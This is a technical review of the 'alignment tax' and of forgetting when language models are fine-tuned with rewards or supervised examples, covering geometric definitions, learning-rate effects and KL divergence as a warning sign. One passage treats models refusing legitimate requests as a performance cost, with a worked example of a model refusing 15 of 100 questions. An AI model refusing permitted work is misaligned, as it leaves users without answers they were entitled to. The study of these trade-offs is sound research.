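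The design of the reward also affects the size of the tax. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) measured the tax on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, after PPO training with a hand-designed reward. One component of the reward applied different criteria to different types of request, and another checked that the response was relevant. Both helped keep the tax down. Two training runs on models of the same size can therefore have quite different side effects, so model size alone is a poor guide to whether an update was safe.

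Researchers also use "alignment tax" for losses of ability caused by training without a reward. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, credits Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* (2025) with showing that reasoning degrades more than other abilities. Huang and colleagues used supervised training, so their result is evidence about safety training in general and can't show what reward-based training would have done.

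### A geometric definition

Young objects that researchers have measured the tax without defining it mathematically. He starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space. At a given layer, let the unit vector $v$ be the direction that makes the model safer and $c$ the direction that most improves some capability. Alignment training shifts the activations by a vector $\delta$. The safety gain is $\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta$ and the change in capability is $\Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$. A limit $B$ on the length of $\delta$ stands in for the KL penalty.

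If $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $c$, the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

Young defines the tax rate $\tau$ as the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. With one capability, this is $\cos^2\alpha$. Setting $B = 1$ gives the following:

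| Angle | Change in capability at maximum safety (gain of 1) | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At 120°, maximizing safety lowers capability by half a unit, and a developer who accepts no capability loss gives up 13% of the safety gain. At 60°, the tax rate $\tau$ is the same, but capability improves. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so $\tau$ measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, but not whether improving one helps or harms the other. Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but his formula gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$ there, so both rise together, and the conflict is instead at 180°. Predictions of capability loss from this theory should use the signed cosine.

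The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes with model size. Young divides the rate into a fixed part, which comes from real connections between safety and a capability in the data, and a part that arises only because many features share a limited number of dimensions. If the unrelated capabilities point in random directions, the second part is about $m'/d$, where $m'$ is the number of those capabilities and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Forty such capabilities would add 0.04 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.004 in one with 10,000. Scaling can solve the problem if a task's tax rate shrinks as models get wider, but if the rate levels off, the conflict is more fundamental.

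Bai and colleagues' results fit this prediction, while InstructGPT's mostly don't. Neither set of results is a proper test, because the loss depends on both the angle and how far training moved the model, and neither paper measured the angle. Young himself doesn't count earlier findings as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable parameter ranging from full conflict to independence would fit them.

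I would also be cautious about the assumptions. The calculation treats changes as small and linear, works at one layer, and in its basic form allows equal movement in every direction. It also requires a single safety direction. Young cites evidence that refusal has roughly one direction, but rewarding answers that people like probably changes many things at once, including length and tone.

### Can the tax be negative?

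Under Young's formula, alignment can improve capability, and some researchers think this is already normal. RLHF made language models so much easier to use that companies adopted it for commercial reasons. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved programming even in models that already had extra training on code. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls such methods "alignment windfalls" because they benefit the company in the short run and the public in the long run. If enough of them exist, nobody has to be persuaded to accept a loss for the sake of alignment.

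Sceptics reply that "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing here. A model that ignores instructions is neither, so people's preference for the tuned model is little evidence of its underlying skill. A better test is whether the original model, with a well-chosen prompt, can do things that the tuned one can't. The InstructGPT experiments found an alignment tax on SQuAD. With four example passages, GPT-3 scored 69.8 and the PPO model 52.0, even though labellers greatly preferred the PPO model's responses to customers' prompts.

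Another reply is that Bai and colleagues compared their models with ones that had received no RLHF. The benefit could have come entirely from training for helpfulness, and the harmlessness training could have reduced it somewhat. Measuring any such reduction requires a comparison with a model trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues trained such models and found them far easier to provoke into harmful responses.

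In its older sense, the term refers to how much longer it takes to build a safe AI system than a dangerous one when each is built as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky and Christiano were talking about this gap, which could exist even if most alignment work improves AI systems. Comparing benchmark scores before and after RLHF can't measure it.

### Money, refusals and lost skill

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates three things that the older meaning combines. A performance tax is a fall in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money, labour and computing power that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Computing power was a small part of that, since Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest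 PPO-ptx model took 1.6% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. Leike also recalled that the whole alignment process took about nine months for GPT-3.

Leike suggests expressing the performance tax as the extra computation a model needs during use to get back to its old score. If a model has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the computation, so the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% because it doesn't subtract the one answer those tasks would have needed anyway.) This measure allows different losses to be compared in money, but it assumes there is a way to pick out the best answer. It also fails when a model has lost an ability completely, since no number of attempts will bring back the old score.

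Leike also counts the refusal of legitimate requests as a performance tax. That is reasonable from a customer's point of view, because a refused request is a failed one, but it is less useful for finding out what an update did to a model. Suppose the starting model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One updated model refuses 15 questions and gets 68 of the remaining 85 right, which is still 80%. Another refuses nothing and also gets 68 right. A benchmark would show the same alignment tax of 12 points for both, but only the second model has become less accurate on the questions it answers.

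## Whether reward-based fine-tuning forgets more or less than supervised fine-tuning

The InstructGPT results left it unclear how much damage came from the supervised stage and how much from the reward-based stage. Later researchers trained copies of the same model on the same task, one with each method. In 2025, several teams found that reward-based fine-tuning caused far less forgetting. In late 2026, two studies suggested that much of the gap arose because the learning rate in the supervised runs had been too high.

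### The same tasks trained both ways

Chen and colleagues started from four instruction-tuned models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each run trained a model on one of three target tasks:

- IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check
- MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam
- Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number from a given set of numbers

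The gain is the rise in accuracy on the target task. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on $M$ other tests:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(A_j(\text{starting model}) - A_j(\text{updated model})\big)$$

Here $A_j$ is accuracy on test $j$. The other tests were the two remaining target tasks, a mathematics test, and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

The team compared three methods. SFT used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Self-SFT used the starting model's own correct answers, selected from five attempts at each prompt. The reward-based method was GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. These are the results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

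| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In the two smaller models, the drop after GRPO was never more than 1.6 points, compared with 6.2 to 29.5 points after SFT and 3.0 to 34.6 after Self-SFT. SFT also made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model worse at conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, fell from 41.6% to 23.5% (IFEval), 11.6% (MMLU) and zero (Countdown). After GRPO it stayed between 41.2% and 43.1%.

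GRPO differs from SFT in that it can include a KL penalty, weights responses by their advantage, and trains on responses from the current model. Chen and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences matters. Removing the penalty changed little in most runs. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm, which they ran without an advantage estimate. Its drops were close to GRPO's on MMLU and Countdown but larger on IFEval, at 7.7 points for Llama 8B and 2.9 for Qwen 7B. REINFORCE also raised the Llama model's accuracy on Countdown by only 7.5 points, against 60.4 for GRPO, and because the model learned less, it had less opportunity to forget.

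Better evidence comes from Iterative-SFT, which keeps the supervised loss but collects new responses from the current model at the start of each pass through the prompts. In the Qwen models, it matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. Supervised training on responses saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. The team concluded that reward training forgets less mainly because it uses on-policy data, and that this data needn't always come from the latest version of the model.

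### Why the opposite result seemed likely

This finding was surprising because of the KL divergences that the two methods minimise. If $\pi^{*}$ is the distribution of example answers, the SFT loss for a prompt is

$$-\sum_y \pi^{*}(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + H(\pi^{*})$$

where $H(\pi^{*})$, the entropy of the examples, doesn't depend on the model. SFT therefore minimises the forward KL, with the target distribution first. Reward training with a penalty minimises the reverse KL, with the model first and the reward-tilted policy as the target.

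Forward KL becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something common in the target distribution, so minimising it pushes the model to cover every peak, or mode, of that distribution. Reverse KL penalises a model less for concentrating on one mode and ignoring another. On this reasoning, reward training should lose more old behaviour than supervised fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues studied the puzzle using bell curves on a line. The target had an old mode at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new mode at 3.5 with the other 25%. They measured how much the model's curve overlapped each mode, from 0 to 1, and stopped training when the overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9.

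In the first version, the model was a single bell curve that began near the old mode. Its overlap with the old mode fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. Forward KL stretched the curve towards the new mode while part of it still covered the old one, as the usual reasoning predicts.

In the second version, the model had two bell curves, one near the old mode and a smaller one at 0.5. The order reversed, with forward KL reducing the overlap with the old mode by 0.12 and reverse KL leaving it largely intact. The samples used for forward KL all came from the new mode, and one way to make them more probable is to take weight from the old curve. Under reverse KL, the smaller curve moved to the new mode instead. Chen and colleagues consider the second version more realistic because a language model has many ways of responding.

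Training with reverse KL also caused forgetting when the smaller curve started between 4 and 6 units from the new mode, instead of the original 3. If language models behave similarly, reward training is more likely to cause forgetting when the starting model produces nothing close to the rewarded behaviour.

The simulation also used different learning rates for the two objectives, a weakness that turned out to matter for real models. The forward KL run that showed forgetting used a rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL failed to learn the new mode, but the team tried no rates in between.

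### Losing an old behaviour and distorting it

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) formalized the two-mode picture and proved theorems about it. They distinguish mass forgetting, in which the model stops using the old mode, from old-component drift, in which the model still uses the old mode but that mode has moved away from the correct behaviour.

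Let $w$ be the probability that the model gives to the old mode. If the modes don't overlap and the training examples all come from the new one, the forward KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q) = \log\frac{1}{1-w} + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

where $q$ is the whole model and $q_{\text{new}}$ is its version of the new mode. The first term is 1.39 when $w$ is 0.75, 0.69 when $w$ is 0.5, and zero only when $w$ is zero. SFT on new examples therefore has an incentive to remove the old mode completely, even if the model represents it perfectly. The paper proves that this also holds when the modes overlap.

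For reverse KL, suppose that the target keeps a share $\alpha$ for the old mode. The matching term is then

$$w\log\frac{w}{\alpha} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

which is smallest at $w=\alpha$, so the old mode survives. Drift is small too if the modes are far apart. For bell curves of the same shape, the bound on the force that moves a correct old mode contains the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2, 0.14 at 4 and 0.01 at 6.

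These results depend heavily on the choice of targets, because the supervised target contains only new behaviour, while the reverse KL target contains the old behaviour by assumption. If a tenth of the supervised examples came from the old behaviour, the best supervised model would keep a tenth of its probability there.

In reward training, the target includes old behaviour only because of the KL penalty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analysed TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one hard problem while searching for its solution. They found that when the old and new modes overlap and the new one has a higher reward, the old mode disappears at the optimum unless the penalty is strong enough. Yet in *Retaining by Doing*, models trained with GRPO and no KL penalty forgot little, so the theorem about reverse KL can't fully explain their results.

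The bell curves also leave out prompts, even though a model can stop using an old method for arithmetic and still translate French as well as before. Most of the losses in Chen and colleagues' experiments were on tests whose prompts differed from the training data, and the two-mode theory doesn't describe how training causes those losses.

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that does include prompts, using a simple classifier that can express each answer in several styles, such as "4" and "four". In SFT, the teacher's answers are always correct but use some styles more than others. Learning these style preferences changes the scores of whole groups of answers on other prompts, which can switch the model from a right answer to a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on style, so reward training keeps the styles balanced if they start balanced.

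Liang and colleagues proved that, under particular conditions, SFT can forget in this way while reward training makes no errors. Even then, the SFT errors eventually disappear if training continues with small enough steps. Reward training is less protected in practice than in the theorem because real models already prefer some styles, and Soubki and colleagues' work on trait hitchhiking shows that a reward can amplify a style that accompanies correct answers.

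### Does it matter which examples cause an update?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar gap but explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. Averaged across tasks, final accuracy was 10.4 points below its earlier peak with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO.

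General knowledge followed the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model scored 47.5% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after SFT, and 48.3% after GRPO. Training on all seven tasks at once with SFT still reduced the score to 33.2%, so the order of the tasks was not the main problem. But ReMax, another reward-based algorithm, also did badly, scoring 35.4%. These scores are for prompts that asked the model to reason first. Without that request, the model trained with ReMax scored one point higher than the starting model.

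Lai and colleagues think GRPO forgets less than SFT because its updates are selective. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward, whereas SFT always pushes the model towards the example answer, even on problems far too hard for it. In their view, these forced updates cause much of the forgetting.

Their evidence for this is weak. They showed that training on hard problems made accuracy on the target task rise and then fall, which concerns learning rather than forgetting. They also removed problems that the model couldn't solve before GRPO training. This roughly halved the data, but forgetting increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

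Chen and colleagues point to REINFORCE as evidence against the explanation. However, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no advantage estimate, REINFORCE gets no learning signal from wrong answers either, so it is selective in much the same way. Self-SFT is a better counterexample. It trains only on problems the model has already solved, yet the smallest Llama model still lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU.

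Lai and colleagues also used very different settings for the two methods. SFT had a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 24 examples, while GRPO had a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and batches of 512 responses or prompts, depending on how the software counts them. GRPO also learned some tasks less well. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it to only 41.3%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where SFT learned to answer scientific questions faster but forgot more.

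Forgetting may also depend on how well the example answers suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. Forgetting was much broader in the Gemma model, which the paper attributes to a better match between the two Qwens. But sharing a model family with the teacher doesn't always mean less forgetting. Chen and colleagues used a Llama teacher, and their larger Llama student forgot more than their larger Qwen student on all three tasks.

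### The learning rate changes the comparison

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated two of Chen and colleagues' three tasks with the Llama models. They first used the learning rates in the original team's released code and reproduced the severe forgetting. For the larger model, that rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, although the appendix of *Retaining by Doing* gives $5\times10^{-6}$. Joshi and colleagues then lowered the learning rate and the batch size and changed nothing else. Each cell gives the change on the target task, followed by the average change on the other tests:

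| Model and target task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Almost all of the forgetting under SFT disappeared. In the larger model, SFT now forgot about as little as GRPO, though it learned IFEval less well. In the smaller model, GRPO still had an advantage of about 3 points on the other tests. The comparison somewhat favors SFT, because Joshi and colleagues chose SFT's settings with retention in mind but ran GRPO only with settings meant to match the original.

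Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, with Self-SFT. This reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same target accuracy, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. Joshi and colleagues also made the batches smaller, which gives the model more updates per pass. In the MMLU run with the larger model, the gentler settings meant eight times as many updates at a fifth of the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues don't try to explain the effect, but the model could have moved just as far in total, so the size of each step may be what matters.

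They left out Countdown because the released example answers contained no reasoning. SFT on those answers may have taught the model to reply with a bare equation, which could also help explain its zero win rate in conversation after that training. In Joshi and colleagues' own experiments, most of the damage was likewise on tests where the model writes its answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options.

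In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated the factors more cleanly by using distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can write the training text, and training can minimise KL divergence in either direction, so the researchers could vary the text source, KL direction and learning rate independently. In their main experiments, they trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, then measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks.

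At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the average score on those benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. On-policy text did not consistently reduce forgetting at either rate. In a finer comparison on arithmetic, text written by the teacher led to slightly less forgetting than on-policy text in nearly every case. With forward KL, the higher rate caused more forgetting but reached about the same target accuracy as the lower one.

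Students that learned from on-policy text also did better on a harder version of the arithmetic task. In another test, the team told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL largely kept answering in English, but those trained under the other three combinations switched almost completely to Spanish. A benchmark that scores only final answers could miss this switch.

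However, the study used distillation, where a teacher gives detailed feedback on every token. In reward training, a verifier gives one number for a whole response. The students also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each teacher came from the same model family as its student. The study is strong evidence that on-policy text alone doesn't prevent forgetting, but it doesn't show that reward training and SFT cause equal forgetting at the same learning rate.

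### Estimating the risk from a training recipe

The learning rate is the first thing to check. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that it controls both how far the parameters move and how much training costs. A higher rate makes training cheaper, so developers have a reason to set it high. How they choose it also matters. When Joshi and colleagues selected SFT settings for a chemistry task by target accuracy alone, they gained 2.2 points on the task but lost 7.1 more points elsewhere than when they considered both kinds of performance.

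| Feature of the recipe | Likely effect on forgetting | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | More | Strong for SFT and distillation in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but largely untested for reward training |
| Settings chosen by target score alone | More | Good for SFT, though on some tasks the choice made no difference |
| SFT on another model's answers, instead of reward training | More at commonly used settings | Well replicated, but careful tuning removes most of the gap |
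| On-policy responses | Less, or no effect | Disputed: Chen and colleagues found a large benefit and Piskorz and colleagues found none |
| Target behaviour far from what the starting model does | More | Weak, mainly from simulations |
| KL penalty on the training prompts | Little effect on average | Fairly consistent in small models, with exceptions |

Lai and colleagues report one of the exceptions for the KL penalty. When they removed the penalty, average accuracy on the seven tasks hardly changed, but training became unstable. On a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in a picture, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning, but rose when it didn't.

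Reward-based fine-tuning can still damage a model's other abilities, even if it forgets less than SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and Chen and colleagues both found that it forgets less. However, the bound that Luo and colleagues proved limits the loss on an old task only while the model stays close to its earlier behaviour on that task. The favourable results also come mostly from short runs with automatic checks. For example, two passes through the MMLU data take about 190 updates at the batch size that Chen and colleagues report. None of these comparisons used a reward model trained on human preferences, as InstructGPT did, so they provide little evidence about the risk of RLHF.

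## Using KL divergence from the starting model as a warning sign

Running a full set of tests throughout training takes a lot of compute, so developers look for simpler signs that a model is losing abilities. One candidate is the KL divergence between the starting model and the current one. Lambert reports that practitioners already watch it, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that the divergence on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks, regardless of the training method.

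That would be useful because a developer always has the training prompts but can't list every ability at risk. The evidence is good within the set-ups that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, but later work suggests the relation transfers poorly to other set-ups.

### The evidence for the relation

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on the separate tasks of mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, Winogrande (a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to) and HumanEval. They tested the robot model for forgetting by having it open and close drawers.

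For each task, the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method reached. Models trained with GRPO learned the new task with almost no loss on the old ones, while those trained with SFT reached similar accuracy only by forgetting a lot. The gap was widest in mathematics. The SFT learning rates for the language models ran from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$. The lowest was the same as the lower rate at which Piskorz and colleagues saw little forgetting in distillation.

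Shenfeld and colleagues then plotted forgetting against KL(starting ‖ updated), which they call forward KL. The usual KL penalty in reward training reverses the order of the two models. For the language models, a quadratic curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a toy task, because hundreds of networks could be trained on it. A small network looks at a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if the picture shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. Many different ways of answering therefore earn full marks, as they can in a language model. The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothes. It was then fine-tuned on the digits alone and tested to see how much worse it had become at recognising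 clothes.

Reward training and SFT fell on the same curve here, with an R² of 0.96. Two sets of SFT labels also gave the same curve, although one set used only the digits 0 and 1 and the other used 0, 1, 4 and 5. Other measures of change did worse:

| Measure of change in the digit task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(starting ‖ updated) | 0.96 |
| KL(updated ‖ starting) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
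| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Summed absolute weight change | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues write that no other measure came close to the first direction of KL divergence in predictive power, but the second direction came within 0.03. This matters because reward trainers usually log the second direction.

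They also tested the idea that reward training preserves abilities by changing fewer weights. Few weights appeared to change because bfloat16, a low-precision number format, rounds small updates away. When they trained in 32-bit precision, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was identical.

A high learning rate could increase both KL and forgetting, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. The best test of this used "oracle" labels, which kept the starting network's relative preferences among the correct digits and ruled out the incorrect ones. These labels give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible shift from the starting network. A network trained on them with SFT forgot less than one trained with rewards. SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained network also matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In the toy task at least,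 forgetting depended more on the final distribution than on the training algorithm.

### Why reward training might stay close

Reward training differs from SFT both in whose responses it uses and in whether wrong responses lower a probability. To separate these factors, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task:

| Source of responses | Learns from correct and incorrect responses | Learns from correct responses only |
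|---|---|---|
| The current model | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Other models | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce gives every correct response a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL, so Shenfeld and colleagues concluded that on-policy data was the decisive factor.

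Training on a model's own responses does not always preserve its other abilities. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra information, such as feedback, and corrects the model's responses token by token. They trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With self-distillation, accuracy on tool use fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% at the end, while GRPO finished above the original model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the model's parameters and responses more than GRPO did. Distance from the starting model therefore seems to explain the loss better than the source of the data alone.

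Shenfeld and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Take one prompt and a reward of 1 or 0. Let $\pi(\text{correct})$ be the total probability that the model gives to correct responses, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid \text{correct})$ be its distribution among them. For any distribution $q$ that contains no wrong responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big) - \log \pi(\text{correct})$$

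The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest perfect distribution is the one that makes the first term zero. That distribution keeps the model's correct responses in their existing proportions.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to correct answer A, 0.1 to correct answer B and 0.6 to a wrong answer. Of all the policies that always answer correctly, the one closest to this model gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the model is 0.92 nats. SFT on examples where the answer is always B leads to a policy that is equally accurate but has a divergence of 2.30 nats.

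Sampling from the model and discarding wrong responses produces the closest perfect distribution, and a policy-gradient step moves the model towards it. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeating this process converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^{*} \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^{*}$ is the set of policies with perfect reward and $\Pi$ is the set that the model can represent.

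The theorem requires a binary reward, a finite set of responses and a convex family of policies. The detailed version requires an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Each update must also fit its target exactly, or with errors whose sum stays finite. Real training instead takes one gradient step at a time, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form such a family. The detailed version also assumes that every policy gives every response some probability, so no policy can earn perfect reward if any response is wrong. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a limit that training might approach.

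It also doesn't explain forgetting, because it concerns responses to a single prompt and has no term for what happens on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack a mechanism linking a large shift on the new task to damage elsewhere.

### Where the relation breaks down

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because they trained models on familiar material. Lai and colleagues, for example, used datasets two to seven years older than their model, which may have seen similar data in pre-training. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called MRCL from five vision-language tasks released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which Qwen3-VL models had plenty left to learn, and checked that the model generally gave the correct answers lower probability than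 it gave those in the older datasets.

After training on all five tasks in turn, the models had lower average scores on 11 outside benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 50.1% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 35.0% |
| 4 billion | 59.5% | 53.1% | 50.9% | 44.9% |
| 8 billion | 59.7% | 55.0% | 53.7% | 51.0% |

Reward training still caused less forgetting than SFT, but it lowered average scores by 4 to 9 points. Scores on individual tests showed larger changes in both directions. In the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 56.9% to 65.1%, but lowered accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding, from 68.2% to 47.6%. A single KL value for the whole run could not distinguish the gain from the loss.

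Luo and colleagues think the divergence that matters is the one on old tasks, measured on responses generated by the old model. Their bound on the loss, introduced earlier, is $B\sqrt{H\bar{D}/2}$, where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is that divergence per token.

The proof first bounds the change in expected reward by $B$ times the total variation between the two models' response distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of this bound over prompts is at most $\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL over prompts. Finally, the KL for a whole response is $H$ times the mean KL per token.

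With a reward range of 1, responses of up to 500 tokens and a mean KL of only 0.0001 per token, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most $\sqrt{250 \times 0.0001} = 0.158$, or about 16 percentage points. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, the mean KL would have to be 0.0000004 or lower. For responses of 5,000 tokens, a mean KL of 0.0001 allows a loss of up to 50 points. Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound, because a model can reword its answers without making them worse.

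Luo and colleagues compared KL on old tasks for GSPO and their own method, CPO, which forgot less and had a lower KL. They did not test whether this KL predicts forgetting across many runs. They also didn't plot forgetting against KL on the new task, so their experiments don't directly refute *RL's Razor*. The experiments do suggest that holding down KL on the new task doesn't reliably protect against forgetting, since the usual penalty gave GRPO no consistent benefit in final accuracy.

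One likely reason for the disagreement is that pairs of tasks differ in how much of a change on one task carries over to the other through shared weights. If that fraction is fairly stable for a given pair, KL on the new task will rise and fall with KL on the old one, but the relationship would differ for another pair.

The figures from Chen and colleagues fit this account. Across 18 runs, the correlation between KL(starting ‖ updated) and the average drop on other tests was 0.52, or 0.37 without the six GRPO runs. A small Qwen model trained on its own correct MMLU answers had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tests, while a small Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and gained 0.6 points. Any KL threshold low enough to flag the Qwen run would also have wrongly flagged the Llama run.

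Two smaller studies found weak or reversed relations. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal trained two models on synthetic news or biomedical documents, without a reward, in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). They correlated KL on the training data with losses on IFEval and on mathematics. All four correlations were positive for the news documents (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative for the biomedical ones (as low as −0.55).

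Each correlation used only six data points, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none was. Forgetting was also generally milder after the biomedical training, which left less variation to explain. The study is a reason to doubt that the relation is universal, but it is too small to show that KL is uninformative.

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, compared five trained versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two had almost identical drift (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the first retained 82.6% of the original scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU, while the second retained 95.2%. Across all five versions, the correlation between drift and forgetting was −0.08. Nie measured drift from the words in the models' partial responses, not from their probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about KL.

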